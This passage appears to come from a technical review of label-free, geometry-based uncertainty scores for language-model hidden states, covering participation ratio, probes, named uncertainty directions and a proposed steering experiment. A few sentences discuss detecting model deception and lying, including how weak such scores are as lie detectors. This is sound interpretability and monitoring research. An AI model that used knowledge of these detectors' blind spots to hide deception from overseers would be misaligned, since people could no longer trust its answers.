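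A label-free score is therefore a reasonable choice when starting work in a new domain, when there are fewer than one or two hundred labelled answers and the goal is to decide which answers a person should check first. Ranking answers requires no threshold, and the first few dozen checks can confirm the sign of the correlation between scores and labels, if they include some answers with low scores. The checked answers can then be used to train a probe. A label-free score can also make sense when topics change faster than people can label answers.

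The case for these measures is weaker where labels are impossible to get, as with suspected deception, because nobody could check whether high or low scores indicate deception. A geometric score is also not the obvious first choice among label-free scores. In OpenHalDet, perplexity scored higher on average than EigenScore on all four models, took about a hundredth of the time, and needed only one answer.

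## What a change in dimension says about an internal state

Suppose effective rank rises when a model is uncertain, and a study has ruled out length, format and wording as causes. The rise would mean that the hidden states spread more evenly over their directions. It would not show which directions those are or what they represent, because the calculation discards that information.

### Rotations and shifts

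Let H be an activation matrix with one hidden state per row, and let R be a rotation of the space, so that R times its transpose Rᵀ is the identity matrix. Rotating every hidden state turns H into HR. The dot products between the rows are then:

(HR)(HR)ᵀ = HRRᵀHᵀ = HHᵀ

The eigenvalues of HHᵀ are the squared singular values of H, so the rotation doesn't change the spectrum or any measure computed from it, with or without centring. Distances between hidden states depend on the same dot products, so neighbour-based estimates don't change either. The proof does not cover methods that treat each coordinate separately, such as standardization.

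Randomly rotating the hidden states at one layer would leave every measure of dimension unchanged, but it would probably turn the network's output into nonsense, because the weights of later layers respond to particular directions.

Centring removes a shift in the same way, because adding a vector c to every hidden state h also adds c to the mean μ, and (h + c) − (μ + c) = h − μ.

For example, suppose hidden states have two coordinates, one for the subject of a text and one for doubt. The states (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have eigenvalues of 8 and 2 and a participation ratio of 1.47. Rotating them by 90 degrees gives (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Most of the variation is now in doubt instead of subject, but the participation ratio is still 1.47. Adding five to the doubt coordinate of all four original states doesn't change the ratio either.

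Without centring, the participation ratio changes with the shift, but the change is hard to interpret because a shift of one unit towards doubt raises the ratio from 1.47 to 1.96, while a shift of five units lowers it to 1.16.

A centred measure can also respond if the state affects only some of the rows. Suppose a text's token states have a variance of 1 in each of ten directions, and half of the token states then shift along an eleventh. A shift of 2 units adds a variance of 1 and raises the participation ratio from 10 to 11. A shift of 6 units adds a variance of 9 and lowers the ratio from 10 to about 4. Mild doubt could therefore raise the dimension while strong doubt lowers it.

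True and false answers seem to differ mostly by a shift in activations, as Lee and colleagues found. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with 11 language models in *The Confidence Manifold*. Local intrinsic dimension can in principle detect such a shift if the reference set stays fixed, but in their experiments its AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58.

### A confused world model

A world model is a network that learns to predict how an environment will respond to actions, so that a program can plan by simulating the results. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) trained small versions of a world model called DreamerV3 on simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. The network updates a hidden state of 256 numbers at every step. The paper calls the model confused when its observations have differed sharply from its predictions for several steps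 in a row.

A linear probe trained to recognize surprising steps tracked the recent history of surprise. A running count of recent surprising steps, with each step further back counting 5 percent less, explained 80 percent of the variation in the probe's score, while surprise at the current step explained 52 percent. The main test compared states with equal current surprise but a ninefold difference in the model's error in reconstructing its observations. On the cart task, the probe separated the high-error states from the low-error ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for disagreement between five separately trained models, a standard measure of uncertainty.

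The probe's direction was 88 degrees from the space spanned by the top 50 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the hidden states vary most. A random direction in 256 dimensions would be about 64 degrees from that space. The participation ratio depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues, so it would hardly register a change along the probe's direction. A log-determinant score might, because it gives small eigenvalues as much weight as large ones, but it would respond just as much to noise in any other low-variance direction.

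Part of the angle may come from the way linear classifiers work. Suppose confusion raises two uncorrelated coordinates by 1 each, and their variances are 100 and 1. The best classifier weights them in the ratio 1 to 100, because the first coordinate is much noisier. The classifier's direction is then more than 89 degrees from the high-variance axis, although the shift is at 45 degrees. The measured angle therefore describes the direction the probe reads, which may differ from the direction in which confusion moves the hidden state.

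The result was also less clear on other tasks. The AUROC averaged about 0.65 on a task with a reaching arm and 0.40 on one with a pendulum, which is below chance. The study does not establish that confusion guides the model's behaviour. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden state changed the probe's later scores and the decisions that Aadithiyan computed from them, but it did not clearly change the model's next-step predictions.

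### Important directions with little variance

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a state can matter a great deal while taking up little variance. It describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, one easy and one hard. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy answer accounted for more than 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 percent.

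Complicated features can take up less variance in a network's activations than simple ones. One reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more variance. Training the network on the complicated feature first narrowed the gap. Another reason is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Whether a model knows an answer may also take up little variance, if it is a complicated feature of the input.

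The effect of a direction on the output depends on how far the hidden states vary along it and how strongly later layers respond to that variation. A spectrum measures only the variation. If the states typically vary by 10 units in one direction and the output changes by 0.01 per unit, the effect is 0.1. If they vary by only 0.5 units in another direction but the output changes by 4 per unit, the effect is 2.

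In GPT-2, *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 2 of 768 dimensions captured 90 percent of the variance after the third block, but keeping only those two ruined the model's predictions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measured effects on the output in nats, a unit for the difference between probability distributions. Changes along the eight most influential directions moved the output by 6.0 nats on average, compared with 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen models, however, the most influential directions and those with the most variance covered roughly the same part of the space.

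A model can also need a high-variance direction even when variation along it reveals little about a particular text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed the hidden state's coordinate along the top principal component at its overall average. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each token position instead left the loss at 2.60, so most of the useful variation along that direction reflected a token's position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss still rose from 2.58 to 4.44 with the position average, so the direction must also carry information other than position.

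### Several causes for one number

Different causes can produce nearly the same dimension. The formula for random vectors in the section on length gives a participation ratio of 11.8 for 20 tokens spread over 30 directions, and 11.7 for 40 tokens spread over 17 directions. Someone who sees only the ratio therefore cannot tell a short, varied text from a long, uniform one.

Richer content is another possible cause of higher dimensionality. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared how models of different sizes represent emotions. The largest direction accounted for 31.6 percent of the variance in a model with 2 billion parameters and 26.7 percent in one with 27 billion, and the participation ratio was about 1.5 higher in the larger model. The paper does not establish whether larger models represent emotions less distinctly or only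 spread them over more directions.

The table lists the main explanations for a change in dimension, each with a further measurement that would help to test it.

| Dimension | Possible cause | Further measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Uncertainty | Whether sampled answers differ in meaning |
| Higher | Conflict with stored knowledge | The same prompt with a claim that agrees with that knowledge |
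| Higher | Incoherence | Contradictions in the text itself |
| Higher | Richer content | Correct texts with as much detail |
| Higher | Longer input | The same number of tokens from each text |
| Lower | Confidence | Whether sampled answers agree |
| Lower | Memorization | A model trained without the text or image |
| Lower | Repetition | The share of repeated tokens |

Some of these causes overlap. A memorized answer is usually confident, and an uncertain model may write more. The direction of the change also depends on the measure. In experiments by Yeats and colleagues, incoherent text raised matrix entropy but lowered the hidden score. In most cases, the further measurement is more useful than the dimension for identifying the cause.

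### Useful without an explanation

A measure can be useful for flagging answers even if nobody knows why it rises. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers involve conflict, 20 percent involve uncertainty and 70 percent involve neither, and that the score is high for 80 percent of the first group, 60 percent of the second and 20 percent of the third. A high score then raises the chance that an answer involves conflict or uncertainty from 30 to 59 percent, which is enough to decide which answers a person should check first. But only 24 percent of the flagged answers involve conflict, so the score would be unreliable as a lie detector.

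The cause matters more when the next step depends on it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is about systems in which one AI component passes its decision to another. An ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while weak search results call for another search. A single confidence score does not distinguish the two, though Shi and colleagues accept that such scores remain useful when the risk is simple.

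There is also a theoretical reason to link uncertainty with dimension. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, study the final step of a language model, which compares the hidden state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. They call a context ambiguous if many next tokens are plausible, and model this as k equally likely tokens. They prove that a model's hidden states need at least 2k coordinates to represent every possible choice of k tokens, so at least 100 coordinates when k is 50.

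With two coordinates, for instance, the token vectors can lie on a circle, and a hidden state that points at one token makes that token the most likely. No hidden state can favour two tokens on opposite sides of the circle over all those in between. With four coordinates, a hidden state can favour any pair of tokens over all the others. In experiments with small transformers, wider hidden states improved predictions for ambiguous contexts but hardly changed those for contexts with one likely continuation, which is consistent with the theory.

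This theorem concerns the width a model needs to handle all possible contexts. It does not imply that the hidden states for one ambiguous prompt will spread over more directions. After "The cat sat on the", a single hidden state represents the whole distribution over "mat", "floor", "couch" and so on, and a matrix containing only that state has rank one. The theorem might be relevant to a matrix with one row for each of many ambiguous contexts, but it does not show that a trained model uses extra directions for them.

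### Directions with names

If it matters which directions are involved, one option is to choose them in advance. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) does this for four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. The method doesn't need answers labelled correct or incorrect.

Braun's group uses the Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic that averages how small changes in a hidden state at one layer affect the final layer. This gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the earlier layer. For each of four kinds of uncertainty, the group averages the directions of words that express doubt and subtracts the average for words that express certainty. They then make the four directions perpendicular to each other and project hidden states onto them.

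Unlike a spectral measure, these projections change if the hidden states rotate or shift. In the two-dimensional example, moving all four states five units along the doubt axis raises their average projection onto it from 0 to 5, while the centred participation ratio stays at 1.47. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also proves that a direction selected this way may account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance.

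The researchers predict errors by combining the four projections at the end of the model's written reasoning into one number and multiplying it by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. The table gives average AUROCs for three reasoning models on four benchmarks. The length-controlled version compares only answers with similar numbers of tokens.

| Score | AUROC | Length-controlled AUROC |
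|---|---|---|
| U-Space projections × entropy | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| Entropy alone | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |

The combined score clearly contains information beyond length, although entropy alone provides much of its accuracy. When length is controlled for, the projections alone did better than entropy on Magistral (0.676 against 0.626), about the same on Gemma 4, and slightly worse on Qwen3.5.

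These results only test whether the score predicts errors. The evidence that the four names are right is more limited. When the researchers compared prompts that did and did not involve conflicting evidence, the difference between the hidden states corresponded to words such as "controversial" and "contentious". Adding the directions to hidden states could also make the models hesitate over simple questions. The directions come from words for doubt, and a model can lie without any sign of doubt, so the directions may not respond to the conflict that Nyoma studied.

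### The missing experiment

Lampinen and colleagues treat a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode information from it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. The steering experiments in U-Space begin to address the second condition. Nobody seems to have tested that condition for effective dimensionality with uncertainty or honesty as the outcome. To do so, researchers would change the dimension at one layer while keeping the prompt and everything else about the hidden states as similar as possible, then check whether the model's answers change.

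Yang and Song have already developed most of the method by editing singular values. They rescale the edited values to keep the total variance the same, and they edit after the layer has computed its attention, so any effect must come from later layers. In GPT-OSS, the edit strengthened attention sinks in later layers on all 30 new prompts, but attention sinks do not measure uncertainty.

The same method could raise the dimension by a chosen amount. For singular values of 3, 2, 1 and 1, taking the square root of each and rescaling raises the participation ratio from 2.27 to 3.27. The mean, the directions and the total variance stay the same. If high dimension makes a model uncertain, this edit should make its sampled answers vary more or make it decline to answer more often. If high dimension helps a model sustain a lie, lowering it should make the model return to the truth more often than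 other edits of the same size do.

A change in behaviour would not be enough to show that dimension caused it, because the edit also amplifies some directions and weakens others, and one of the amplified directions might represent doubt. As a control, researchers could swap singular values between directions, for example by changing the first from 3 to 2 and the second from 2 to 3. This changes the hidden states but leaves every spectral measure the same. They could also reach the same higher dimension in several ways, amplifying different directions each time.

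If the answers changed in the same way whenever the dimension rose, and exchanges of similar size had little effect, the dimension would be a plausible cause. If the effect depended on which directions the edit amplified, a probe or a set of named directions would describe the state better. Large edits can produce hidden states that the network would never reach on its own, so the test should begin with changes no larger than the natural differences between prompts.
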